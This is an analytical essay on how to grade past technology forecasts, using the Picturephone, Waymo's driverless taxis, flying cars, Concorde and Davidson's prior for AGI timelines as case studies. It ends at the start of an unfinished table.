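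Most of the precise examples extend a number that somebody was already measuring, while most of the vague ones are about something new, such as high-IQ machines or a central data store with "wide access". A grader who keeps only the precise forecasts may therefore be left with forecasts about population and fuel economy, which are a poor reference class for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For a forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people 15 and over.

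For a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 17 documents, but only 423 reached the statistical analysis. The other 346 (45%) have no result there. Of the 423, 187 (44%) were about events that had not happened by the time of grading. Across all 769, that share would be 24% if every missing forecast had come true by then and 69% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but the 44% holds for the full set only if the missing forecasts failed at about the same rate.

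Mullins had worked on an earlier study for the US Defense Department, and the paper by Fye and colleagues came from the same study. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), that study warns against forecasts without dates, metrics or testable events. This is good advice for forecasters, but a grader who uses it decades later to choose which forecasts to grade is selecting a sample.

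There is a little evidence on whether the filter changes the success rate. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but had similar success rates. If that holds generally, vagueness may not affect the rate much. But their comparison leaves out forecasts that no one could interpret.

Arb's data weakly suggest that precise forecasts do better. Among the difficult predictions, those about technology with a definite date were right 11 times out of 18, and the rest 14 times out of 44. But Heinlein made 16 of those 44 and got only one right. Without him, the figures are 11 of 17 (65%) and 13 of 28 (46%), a difference that could easily be chance. The dated group also excludes predictions about culture and the economy, so the difference may be due to subject matter rather than dates.

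The same filter affects findings about timing. Fye and colleagues report that forecasts were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long a predicted event would take, which seems to contradict the common view that technology always comes late. But because of censoring, their comparison excludes events that were overdue and had not yet happened when the researchers checked. Any of these that eventually happen will be late.

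A hit rate also needs a baseline, because a forecaster can get any score by mixing safe and wild predictions in the right proportions. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his public bets, largely by betting against people who had made rash claims. That excellent record is almost no evidence of how often new technologies arrive. Fye and colleagues and Mullins each tried to estimate how well random forecasts would have done, but Muehlhauser found neither attempt convincing. Karnofsky admits that he has no numerical benchmark either, and judges the predictions by how hard they look.

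He also notices that people often get 40 to 50% of their "interesting" predictions right, possibly because writers avoid predictions that seem certain, which are dull, and ones that seem absurd, which nobody would believe. If so, the rate reflects which predictions people choose to write about, and it applies to AGI only if AGI is about as uncertain as those predictions usually are.

### Automating the grading

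Arb's work took about eight person-weeks, which is a lot of work to repeat for other writers. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could find and score the predictions instead. He skipped collecting the texts, which had taken Arb five of the eight weeks, and used a single newspaper article by Asimov.

The first model Spicer tried, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, even with its settings fixed to make the output as repeatable as possible. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 varied less, finding 12 to 17. In a run that he considers representative, the model extracted 15 predictions, compared with Arb's 14. It matched 10 of Arb's predictions and gave 7 of those the same score. It missed the other 4 and found nothing that Arb had overlooked.

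Matching 10 out of 14 is decent for a simple prompt, and models have improved a great deal since. The agreement on scores is harder to interpret because Spicer's scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and he adjusted the prompt to bring them closer. He expects that more examples could raise the agreement to about 90%, but a model that has learned to copy Arb's grades would also copy Arb's generous reading of the sports passage.

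Two of the four missing predictions were about birth rates, and Spicer thinks the model didn't classify them as predictions about technology. He thinks it merged the other two, a space station and a return to the Moon "in force", with other predictions about space. People have built a space station but have not returned to the Moon in force, so these count as one hit and one miss if they are listed separately. As a single prediction about space, they are probably a near miss, which Karnofsky would leave out of the percentage and Luu would count as wrong.

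## The picture telephone and the question of what was predicted

Arb and Luu often disagreed about what a writer had committed to, and graders have the same difficulty even with predictions that look clear. People have predicted the picture telephone, which shows the person at the other end, since the nineteenth century. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, spent a fortune on one that hardly anybody wanted, and it became a standard example of a failed technology. Video calls, which are very similar, are now common. Whether the picture telephone counts as a technology that never arrived depends on whether people had predicted a device, its use, or a change in how most people talk to each other.

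### A phone that kept failing

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* traces the picture telephone to an 1878 cartoon in the British magazine *Punch*, and mentions a 1911 story by Hugo Gernsback that put it in the year 2660. The German post office opened a public picture-telephone service between Berlin and Leipzig in 1936, with booths where callers could see each other, and closed it in 1940, during World War II.

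AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and opened public booths in three cities the same year. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27. According to PhoneArena's *Did you know that Bell (now AT&T) had video telephone service*, only about 70 people tried the booths in the first six months, and AT&T had removed them by 1968.

A service for offices and homes followed. *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (Knight, 2020) dates the first call, between the mayor of Pittsburgh and the head of the aluminum company Alcoa, to June 30, 1970. The service opened the next day with 38 sets at eight companies, which paid $160 a month for the first set. AT&T officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year later, Pittsburgh had only 33 sets. AT&T gave up marketing the Picturephone nationwide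 in 1973, when the number of customers peaked at 453, less than half a percent of the number predicted for 1975.

Cost was part of the trouble, since the picture took up about 300 times as much bandwidth as the voice. But Carey and Elton (2010), in *When Media Are New*, point out that cheaper videophones failed too. AT&T's $1,500 color model sold badly after its launch in 1992, as did one from MCI, another phone company, a few years later. In the early 1990s, new digital phone lines and shared technical standards seemed likely to lower costs and make sets compatible, but they made little difference. From 2001 some mobile phones could make video calls, but few people seemed to buy them for that. Promoters and reporters often forgot the earlier attempts. In 1989, 25 years after AT&T's booths, the *New York Times* reported that a new device called Phonavision was the first videophone that the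 general public could use.

Observers also gave reasons why people would never want a picture telephone. Noll's *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) found that customers had liked the Picturephone as an innovation but didn't want to use it themselves. The Invention & Technology column, written after 2000, argues that hardly anyone wants to see or be seen during a phone call, and describes video calls over the Internet as a niche product at best. Even in 2010, when anyone with a webcam could make video calls almost for free, Carey and Elton judged that such calls mattered very little for general communication.

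In the middle of that year Apple released the iPhone 4, which Knight considers one of the first successful large-scale introductions of video calling. Ten years later millions of people were making video calls on their phones every day, and Digital Trends declared the idea of the Picturephone "vindicated".

A grader in 2003 who wrote "never" could have cited four decades of failed products and a plausible theory about why people didn't want them. Plenty of people still turn their cameras off, which fits this theory, but the theory was a poor guide to what people would do once they already had a camera in their pocket and calls were free.

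### Product, function and effect

A good prediction to grade appears in *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 issue of the magazine of Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president, wrote that the telephone had become the most common means of communication over the previous fifty years. He predicted that before the turn of the century, Picturephone would "similarly displace today's means of communication" and make many trips unnecessary.

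If he meant the product, he meant a dedicated set with a black-and-white screen about five inches across, which used three pairs of telephone wires. It had not come into general use by 2000 and has not since. A few hundred customers had one, so it arrived by the most lenient standard, but not by AT&T's own targets. Phones and laptops now do its job, so nobody has much reason to build it again, and a grader can be about as confident as possible in scoring it "never" rather than "late".

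The function is seeing the person one calls. Irwin Dorros, who oversaw the system's engineering, described Picturephone in the same issue as the service "that lets people see as well as hear each other". Video calling has arrived, but the date depends on whether arrival means a working public service or common use. The German booths offered a public service 33 years before Molnar made his prediction. Common use came in the 2010s, more than a decade after his deadline and about three decades after the year in which AT&T had expected a million subscribers.

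The third possibility is a social effect, that people make most of their calls with video. This was plainly false in 2000, and today it is doubtful. An office worker may spend all day in video meetings while a plumber makes twenty voice calls, and it isn't obvious whether a meeting counts as a video call if most of the cameras are off. Letters and voice calls have declined a lot since 1969, as Molnar predicted, but partly because people send text messages instead.

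Molnar also predicted effects on travel. He thought dense population centers would be less necessary, and he hoped city traffic would stop growing. In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) studied past forecasts of how information and communication technology would change traffic and transportation. They identified seven features that point to pitfalls in such forecasts and to things forecasters neglect.

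Carey and Elton describe a trial that shows one way a forecast about travel can be wrong. In Phoenix, Arizona, AT&T and a federal agency paid for a Picturephone network that connected the courts, the jail and the public defender's office. The lawyers met prisoners in person as often as before and used the Picturephone as well, so total communication went up. Molnar's forecast would hold if people needed a fixed number of conversations and had each one in the easiest way. But many useful conversations never take place because arranging them is too much trouble. A video link makes some of these possible without saving anybody a trip.

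Geels and Smit also discuss how sweeping promises give way to more down-to-earth ones. With the Picturephone this took only a few years. In 1969 Molnar compared it to the telephone as an opportunity to enrich "the daily lives of everybody", but after the slow start AT&T conceded that there would probably be no general residential use until the 1990s. Whether the prediction counts as correct therefore depends on which version someone grades. The early version is more likely to be wrong, and it is probably also the one people remember and quote.

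### Three items on a list of ten

Suppose a grader defines each of ten predicted technologies as a product and finds that six have not arrived. Three of the six are like the Picturephone: the device never caught on, but people now do what it was for by other means. If the grader defines those three by their function instead, the non-arrival rate falls from 60% to 30%. The odds of non-arrival fall from 6:4 to 3:7, a factor of 3.5.

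Reclassifying three of ten predictions from misses to hits always raises the hit rate by 30 percentage points, but the effect on the odds of a miss depends on how many misses there were to begin with. Going from four misses to one lowers those odds by a factor of six, while going from three to none lowers them to zero. Reclassifying doesn't add or remove any predictions, so checking how the list was compiled won't reveal the change.

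The Invention & Technology column contains a small real example. Two American magazines predicted, in 1958 and 1960, speakerphones, call forwarding, voice mail, burglar alarms that call the police, worldwide direct dialing, fax machines, portable phones and a phone with a picture. If the last one is a product, one of the eight has not arrived, or 12.5%. If it is a function, all eight have. (The column probably mentions the other seven because they came true, so the example says nothing about predictions in general.)

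### Lipartito's argument about failure

The historian Kenneth Lipartito argued in *Picturephone and the information age* (2003) that whether the Picturephone failed depends on when and how one looks at it. It certainly failed as a product in the early 1970s. But the engineers at Bell Labs were also planning a network that would carry pictures and data. Customers could already dial a computer and read its answers on the Picturephone screen, and the engineers intended to let machines exchange about a million bits per second. The project looks much less like a failure when seen as an early attempt at that kind of network.

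*Illusion of Failure*, an essay on the Picturephone, quotes Lipartito as writing that when such a bold project fails, "others continue along the same road". The essay cites page 95 of his article, which ends on page 81, so the wording may also be inexact. Lipartito published the article before video calls were widely used, so their later popularity can't have prompted his defence of the Picturephone.

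Lipartito is right that poor sales in 1973 couldn't settle what would happen later, but his argument is a weaker reason to count the Picturephone as a success. *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), a reader's summary of his article, concludes that the supposed failure was the precursor of the Internet. But a precursor can anticipate a technology without causing it. Carey and Elton trace the Internet to the Arpanet, a Defense Department network, and much of the Web's early content to text services that ran over telephone lines. People could have built all of these even if AT&T had never leased a Picturephone.

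Carey and Elton call Lipartito's argument a "radical critique" and mostly keep to the customary meaning of failure, which is that a product falls short of its goals at launch. By that standard the Picturephone will always be a failure, whatever phones can do now. The standard is a sensible way to judge AT&T's investment, but it doesn't measure whether people can see each other when they call.

Magaudda and Balbi (2024), who cite Lipartito, write in *Theorizing failure in digital media* that digital failure is "always temporary and transitory". One of their examples is WAP, a 1997 standard for getting online content on mobile phones. It flopped in most Western countries, but browsing the web on a phone later became ordinary. Another is video calling on third-generation mobile networks, which failed and later returned. These examples show that failure is sometimes temporary, but they can't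 support "always", which would set the rate of permanent non-arrival to zero before anyone had graded a prediction. Magaudda and Balbi may mean only that nobody should call a failure final, which is the problem of censoring again.

### Fixing the definition before grading

One objection to grading by function is that anyone who can choose the function afterwards can count almost any prediction as correct. In 1955, Alex Lewyt expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within ten years. If their function is to clean carpets with nuclear energy, people in France already do this, because nuclear plants generate most of the country's electricity. If the function of teleportation is to be present somewhere far away at once, a video call counts as teleportation. And if the function of the Picturephone is to see people at a distance, television did that long before 1969.

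A product definition can also be unreasonably narrow. A grader could require a black-and-white picture with 250 lines, even though Bell Labs was already working on color, conference calls and wall-mounted sets. The same standard would imply that the telephone hasn't arrived, because nobody uses the device that Alexander Graham Bell patented.

The best remedy is to define the predicted technology from the original text before looking at the outcome. One person reads the prediction and writes down what has to exist, how widely people have to use it, and what wouldn't count. A second person, who has no say over the definition, then checks what happened. The first person should finish every definition on the list before the second starts checking, so that nobody relaxes a definition to save a favorite technology. The first person will already know about video calls, but still has to justify the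 definition from the text.

This works very well for AT&T's sales forecasts. The forecast of "100,000 subscribers by 1975" was about AT&T's own service, so the number of people who use Zoom doesn't affect whether it was true. It also works for the vacuum cleaner. Lewyt's company already sold vacuum cleaners that plugged into the wall, so he was almost certainly not predicting another one.

Molnar's prediction is harder to interpret. "Picturephone" was AT&T's registered name for its service, which suggests that he meant the product. But Dorros explained the name by what the service let people do, and Molnar compared it with the telephone in general. "Displace" is also ambiguous. The telephone displaced letters by becoming more common, but people kept writing them. So "similarly displace" might mean that video calls outnumber voice calls, or only that they become an ordinary way to talk. Even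 in 1969, before the outcome was known, two careful readers could have defined the prediction differently and defended both definitions from the text.

If the deadline counts, it matters little whether the prediction meant the product or its function, because neither had displaced anything by 2000. The distinction matters more if the deadline is ignored and the question is whether the technology *ever* arrived, since Picturephone never did but video calling arrived in the 2010s.

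Molnar himself may not have decided whether he was predicting the product or its function. In 1969 a dedicated set on the telephone network was the obvious way to see the person one was calling, so he had no reason to distinguish the two. The difference began to matter only when people could see each other on calls without such a set. Even a careful forecaster can leave out a distinction like that, and later graders won't find it in the text however closely they read.

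In such cases the grader can only grade the item both ways and report both results. If the texts of all three switched items in the list of ten are ambiguous in this way, the non-arrival rate is between 30% and 60%. Dropping the three items instead leaves 3 misses out of 7, or 43%, which looks more precise only because it excludes every prediction whose meaning was in dispute.

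## Driverless cars, flying cars and supersonic airliners

A grader can know a technology's history and still have to decide whether it arrived. Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, when Air France and British Airways retired it, and no airline has flown anything like it since. Driverless cars and flying cars raise the same difficulty. People can now hail driverless cars in parts of some American cities, and inventors have built flying cars in very small numbers for most of a century.

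The difficulty is about the arrival standard, and people use at least five:

1. Working prototype: the machine does its job, with its makers in charge.
2. Official approval: a regulator allows it to operate.
3. Paid public service: members of the public can pay to use it or, if it is something people own, buy it.
4. Common use: it is an ordinary part of life for many people.
5. Continued use: the public can still pay to use it on the day of grading.

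Each of the first four is usually harder to reach than the one before. Continued use doesn't fit as neatly at the end of this order, because a service can run for decades and stay tiny.

| Standard | Driverless cars | Flying cars that also drive | Electric air taxis | Supersonic airliners (Concorde) | Missing, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 1987 | By the 1940s | 2010s | 1969 | 0 |
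| Official approval | 2018 | Mid-20th century | 2023 (China) | 1975 | 0 |
| Paid public service | 2020 | None | None by summer 2026 | 1976 | 1 |
| Common use | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 3 |
| Continued use | Yes | No | No | Ended in 2003 | 2 |

The last column counts flying cars once, and the count is the same whichever kind is used. Two graders can therefore agree on every date in the table and still report non-arrival rates of 0% and 100% for the same three technologies.

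The time between stages also varies a lot. Concorde carried its first paying passengers seven years after its first flight, while driverless cars took 33 years to make the equivalent step. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. He first rode in a Google prototype in 2012. He thinks people make badly wrong forecasts because they confuse how long it takes to get a research idea working with how long it takes to deploy a product at scale, which for hardware is usually decades. For example, someone might see a prototype and predict common use within five years.

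### Driverless cars and the forecasts of the 2010s

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the person does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and can signal the person to take over. At level 4 nobody in the car has to take over, although the car may work only in a limited area or in decent weather. Level 5 removes those limits. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that no company claims to have reached level 5.

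The levels describe what a car can do rather than how far it has spread, which is what the ladder describes. A level 4 car on a test track is still a prototype, and level 2 features can be in common use.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, hoped in 2015 that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driver's license. This forecast of common use was wrong. He later said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly over the next 30 to 50 years, a remark Brooks cited.

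Brooks (2023) also keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that industry executives had made by March 2017 about when driverless cars would arrive. By the end of 2025 the dates of 18 had passed, and Brooks judges that none of the 18 came true on time or has come true since. As with the archives of missed deadlines, the missed dates are clear, but whether any forecast has since come true depends on what counts as driverless. If any of the executives promised only a taxi service with nobody at the wheel, a more lenient grader would call that forecast late rather than unfulfilled, because such a service now exists.

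### How many cities, cars and rides

The service is Waymo, which grew out of the Google project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018 California let Waymo test cars with nobody inside, and in 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. By the end of October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities and preparing to open in London and Tokyo, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

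Sources differ on how many cities Waymo serves. Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the new total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) put it at 13 metropolitan areas. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported a substantial expansion within a single week in October, which did not change the number of cities because Waymo already served all five areas.

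The size of the fleet is less certain because Waymo doesn't disclose exact figures. In February it reported 3,000 vehicles in total. Brooks wrote in the summer that Waymo had permission to operate about 4,000 in San Francisco, but that is more likely the size of the whole fleet.

The figures for rides are better. Waymo provided 15 million in 2025, three times as many as the year before, and by February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 a week. In September 2026 it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzed the source of the California figure, data that Waymo has to give the state's regulator, and also found that the cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles.

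This is well past the third rung, but it isn't common use. In February Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, a rate of about 208 million a year. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for about one mile in 16,000. Even if its mileage has doubled since then, its share would be only about one mile in 8,000.

Continued use is not certain either. Cruise, a rival to Waymo owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the downtown of a major city. It suspended operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. In a reference class of companies, this counts as a withdrawal, but driverless taxis as a technology continued without Cruise. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

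Financial losses could also end the service. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Investors seem willing to keep funding Waymo for now, since it raised $16 billion in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. But Brooks thinks that if Waymo and its much smaller rival Zoox both failed, nobody in the United States would try again for many years. Driverless taxis would then resemble Concorde, which was retired without a successor.

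### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a table of forecasts about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He gave most of them a "no earlier than" date, some a "by" date, and a few the label "not in my lifetime", by which he meant not before 2050.

The table is unusual because it often specifies the stage of development or deployment being predicted. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists a driverless taxi service with fixed stops in one major American city (no earlier than 2021), a service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities (2028), and one with pick-up and drop-off anywhere the passenger chooses (2032). For a robot that can find its way around an ordinary home, it gives separate dates for a laboratory demonstration, an expensive product and an affordable one. Kahn and Wiener would have used a general entry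 such as "new uses of robots in the home", without distinguishing these stages.

Specifying the stage of deployment in a forecast hasn't prevented arguments about whether the forecast was right. In January 2025 Brooks admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032. He doesn't count it because, when he wrote the forecast, "driverless" meant that no person helped the car, even remotely, and Waymo has staff who do. If remote help is allowed, his forecast was about eight years too pessimistic. He has a category for such cases, called "hemming and hawing".

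Waymo replies that its staff don't drive the cars. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) explains that they answer questions from the car, which can reject their advice, and that about 70 of them are on duty at any time for the whole fleet of 3,000. SAE's standard supports Waymo's position. It has distinguished remote assistance from remote driving since 2021, and a car that asks for advice can still be at level 4.

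It is harder to find out how often the cars ask for help. Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo's figures allow a rough check. Four million miles a week is nearly 24,000 an hour, or about 340 for each person on duty. If the cars asked for help every three miles, each person would have to handle an average of about 113 requests an hour, or one every 32 seconds. That's conceivable if most requests are quick questions about a photograph, but it would leave staff little spare time. In February Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to Waymo's chief executives that companies had provided little information about how often staff intervene. In March, after an inquiry, the senator published a report that his office said revealed a "stunning lack of transparency" across the industry.

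A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed that Waymo's cars still sometimes need the staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but many sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. This created a backlog, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

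Brooks is right that the service differs from what people promised in 2017, but one adviser for about 43 cars is also very different from one driver per car, so it seems odd to classify the result as "not arrived". This objection is common on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where commenters discussed the previous year's scorecard in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). Several accused Brooks of changing his criteria after the fact. One predicted that he would refuse to count any car that ever needed help, however rarely. Another pointed out that whether driverless cars exist depends only on the best one, so other companies' failures are irrelevant. His defenders answered that a car that people operate even occasionally isn't driving itself, and that the services still covered almost none of the country.

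It is a little unfair to accuse Brooks of "moving the goalposts", since he is keeping the meaning "driverless" had in 2018. When he did change his criteria, in the summer of 2026, he made his forecast less likely to come true by letting services with remote staff count toward the 50 cities. He still declared it correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and couldn't quintuple that in 2027. By October Waymo was already in 15, so it would only have to slightly more than triple. He will probably still be right, unless suburbs are counted separately. Mesa and Chandler are both among the 100 biggest American cities, and Waymo serves them as part of Phoenix.

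Another complaint on the forum was that "no earlier than" forecasts are too easy. A forecast that flying cars will be in widespread use no earlier than 2025 is correct even if they come in 2060. A defender replied that this ignores what executives were promising at the time, and many people did find Brooks gloomy in 2018. But the complaint matters a great deal to anyone who wants a non-arrival rate from his table, because such a forecast is correct whether the technology comes late or never. Brooks has already marked his forecast about Hyperloop, a scheme for moving passengers through tubes at very high speed, as correct because the last of the companies went out of business. His success rate could reach 100% even if none of these technologies ever arrived. To calculate a non-arrival rate, a grader would have to ignore his marks and check whether the technology in each row exists.

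### Are air taxis flying cars?

In 2018 Brooks used "flying car" in the old sense of a vehicle that can both drive on a road and fly. A few have existed. The best known is the Aerocar, a small American plane that could travel by road with its wings folded away. It received official approval, but hardly anyone ever owned one.

Since then, people have come to use "flying car" mostly for electric aircraft with several rotors that take off and land vertically, and that their makers want to run as taxis. These aircraft can't drive, so a grader who defines the flying car as a product will reject them. A grader who defines it by its function would accept them if that function was to cross a city by air, once the taxis are running, but not if it was to leave from one's own driveway.

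Brooks wrote in the summer of 2026 that no flying cars were in commercial service. In April 2025 Joby, an American company, switched an aircraft with a pilot on board from vertical to forward flight, which is the difficult part. That November it flew from one place to another in Dubai. Its main rival, Archer, cancelled three air show demonstrations in 2025 and promised revenue-earning flights in the second half of 2026. Brooks had also followed two German companies, Volocopter, which went into receivership, and Lilium, which declared bankruptcy twice. A 2022 market report had forecast that air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025, but Brooks puts the actual revenue from flights at zero.

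Approval has come before service in China, where the aviation regulator certified a pilotless two-seater from EHang in 2023. One Hacker News commenter describes it as basically a scaled-up drone and says new batteries had recently raised its flight time from 25 minutes to 48.

When service starts, graders will have to decide whether it counts as a taxi service. Joby has announced three takeoff and landing sites in Dubai, which reminds Brooks of a railway with three stations. A sightseeing flight that lands where it took off would be even harder to count as a taxi service, although passengers would be paying for it.

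The change of meaning also affects one of Brooks's own forecasts, that flying cars won't be available to every American with enough money before 2036. In late 2025 a company called Pivotal was taking orders for the Helix, a single-seat electric aircraft, at $190,000. If the Helix is a flying car, the forecast may be wrong by about ten years, and one commenter argued that flying cars for the very rich already existed under the new definition. By the summer, the head of a company that makes a single-seater had told Brooks of six sales at $4 million each, but Brooks doesn't name the company and the price doesn't match the Helix's. Brooks replies that a journalist needed seven days of training to fly the Helix, was sick for much of it, and could fly only over water or private farmland. The Helix also can't drive, so he has good reason not to count it.

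### Technologies that leave

Concorde burned a lot of fuel, its tickets were very expensive, and it couldn't use its speed over the United States, which banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Air France and British Airways flew only seven planes each. One attempt at a successor comes from the American company Boom Supersonic, which flew a small test plane faster than sound in January 2025 and wants to build an airliner. The test plane is a working prototype, the stage Concorde reached in 1969.

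How to classify Concorde depends on the question. It must count as an arrival when estimating the chance that a predicted technology *never* arrives, because people predicted that passengers would fly faster than sound, and some did for 27 years. But supersonic travel does not belong on a list of predicted technologies that are available today. The prediction that it would become the normal way to cross an ocean failed while Concorde was still flying.

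If a grader checks whether travelers can use a technology now and reports the failures as technologies that never arrived, the count will wrongly include any that arrived and were later withdrawn. Concorde, which retired in 2003, would have counted as an arrival in 2002 and a miss in 2004, although the prediction had not changed.

The earlier model of late arrivals, with π for the share that never arrive and *S*(*t*) for the share of the others still to come, shows how much this can matter. Let *w* be the share of arrived technologies that have since gone away. Then

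share not in use at time *t* = π + (1 − π) × [*S*(*t*) + *w* × (1 − *S*(*t*))]

With π at 15% and *S*(*t*) at 20%, as before, the missing share rises from 32% to about 39% if a tenth of the technologies that arrived have since been withdrawn. Waiting does not remove this excess. Once every late technology has arrived, *S*(*t*) is zero and the missing share should be 15%, but with *w* still at a tenth it levels off at 23.5%. That level would normally be the share of technologies that never arrive, but it now includes some that arrived and left, and a grader who doesn't record withdrawals separately can't tell the two groups apart.

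The remedy is to record the date each technology first reached the chosen rung and the date it dropped off. This also allows for technologies that come back. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, nobody has since, and NASA is now paying for new landers.

### Why flying cars get the hardest test

Few people would call crewed Moon landings a failed prediction, even though only twelve people have walked on the Moon and the last landing was more than fifty years ago. Flying cars are on nearly every list of failed predictions, although they have been built too. People seem to judge the Moon landings only by whether they happened, but flying cars by whether everybody has one.

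This is probably because of what they pictured. Stories about Moon landings involved only a few astronauts, so the real landings matched them. Stories about flying cars showed a sky full of traffic and a vehicle in every garage, so one approved model doesn't look like a fulfilled prediction. The word "car" also suggests something ordinary people own. In the forum discussion, one commenter noted that the basketball player Kobe Bryant had more or less commuted by helicopter, and asked whether a flying car was really so different. The reply was that flying a helicopter takes long and expensive training, whereas anyone is supposed to be able to use a flying car. If that's right, common use is part of what people mean by the term, and a machine for experts or millionaires can't count as a flying car.

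A strict standard is fair for a prediction that really was about everyone. But people also tend to remember the standards that produce striking failures, so salience bias affects the grading even after the list is complete. These standards can be far apart. In Brooks's table, the lowest share of American cars he considers worth forecasting for flying cars is 0.01%, which he calculates as about 26,000 vehicles. Waymo's 4,000 cars are less than a sixth of that, and many people on the forum were saying that self-driving cars had arrived when there were far fewer.

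Suppose a list has twelve technologies. Five are in common use, four are sold as a service to only a few people, and three have never got beyond prototypes. If a paid service counts as arrival, 3 of the 12 have not arrived, or 25%. If only common use counts, 7 have not arrived, or 58%. A compiler who goes by memory might require common use of two of the four niche technologies, because people once promised them to everybody, and accept a paid service for the other two. That gives 5 out of 12, or 42%, which is not the correct figure under either definition.

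The mixture of standards is easy to miss because it sometimes gives the same count as a consistent standard. Most people would probably say that driverless cars are here, that supersonic airliners came and went, and that flying cars never arrived. By that count, one of the three technologies never arrived, the same as in the table's row for paid service. But if Joby started selling air taxi rides in Dubai next year, a grader who used the paid-service standard and accepted air taxis as flying cars would lower the count to zero. Most people would keep it at one because they would still see no flying cars overhead.

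## The reference classes in Davidson's forecast of AGI

A non-arrival rate taken from technologies such as flying cars and airliners is useful for AGI only if a forecast of AGI can use it as an input. Tom Davidson made such a forecast in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, which also funded Mullins's study. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. That person knows nothing about chess computers or chatbots, so most of the forecast has to come from how other technologies turned out.

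Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other settings he found plausible gave a 1% to 18% chance by the end of 2036.

Those figures date from March 2021. Davidson also calculated a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036 assuming it had not arrived by 2025, which is the relevant figure now for anyone who thinks AGI hasn't arrived. The forecast deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, and Davidson told readers to give it less weight the more they trusted evidence about those capabilities. There is far more of that evidence in 2026. A summary quoted on the wiki page *Tom Davidson* describes a later report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, in which he predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being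 able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. That prediction is about the speed of the transition and gives no new estimate of the chance that AGI never comes.

### A yearly chance that falls with failure

Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains with diagrams. Every failed year makes a high chance harder to believe, so the estimate drops a little. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace does this from a starting point of 50%. For AGI that is absurd, since it implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years. Davidson kept the mathematics and replaced the 50% with a much lower number, the first-trial probability. If it is *p*, and *n* years have failed, then

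chance of success next year = 1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

With *p* at 1/300, the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 bring the chance down to 1/370. With Laplace's 1/2, they bring it down to 1/72. Someone who expected the job to take centuries learns little from 70 years of failure. (The formula has a setting for how readily failure changes the estimate. At the other end of the range that Davidson prefers, each failed year counts double and the result is 1/440.)

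A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, said that speaking of a "first trial" makes no sense and called the idea useless. Researchers certainly had no realistic chance of building AGI in 1957, but Davidson answers that the forecast doesn't depend on taking the trials literally. He also tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple rule's. The definition of a trial matters somewhat more. Counting calendar years gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, while counting growth in the number of researchers or in computing power gives about 8% and 15%, respectively. Davidson says the most important input is *p*, which comes from the reference classes.

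### Four classes

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Basis | Davidson's reservations |
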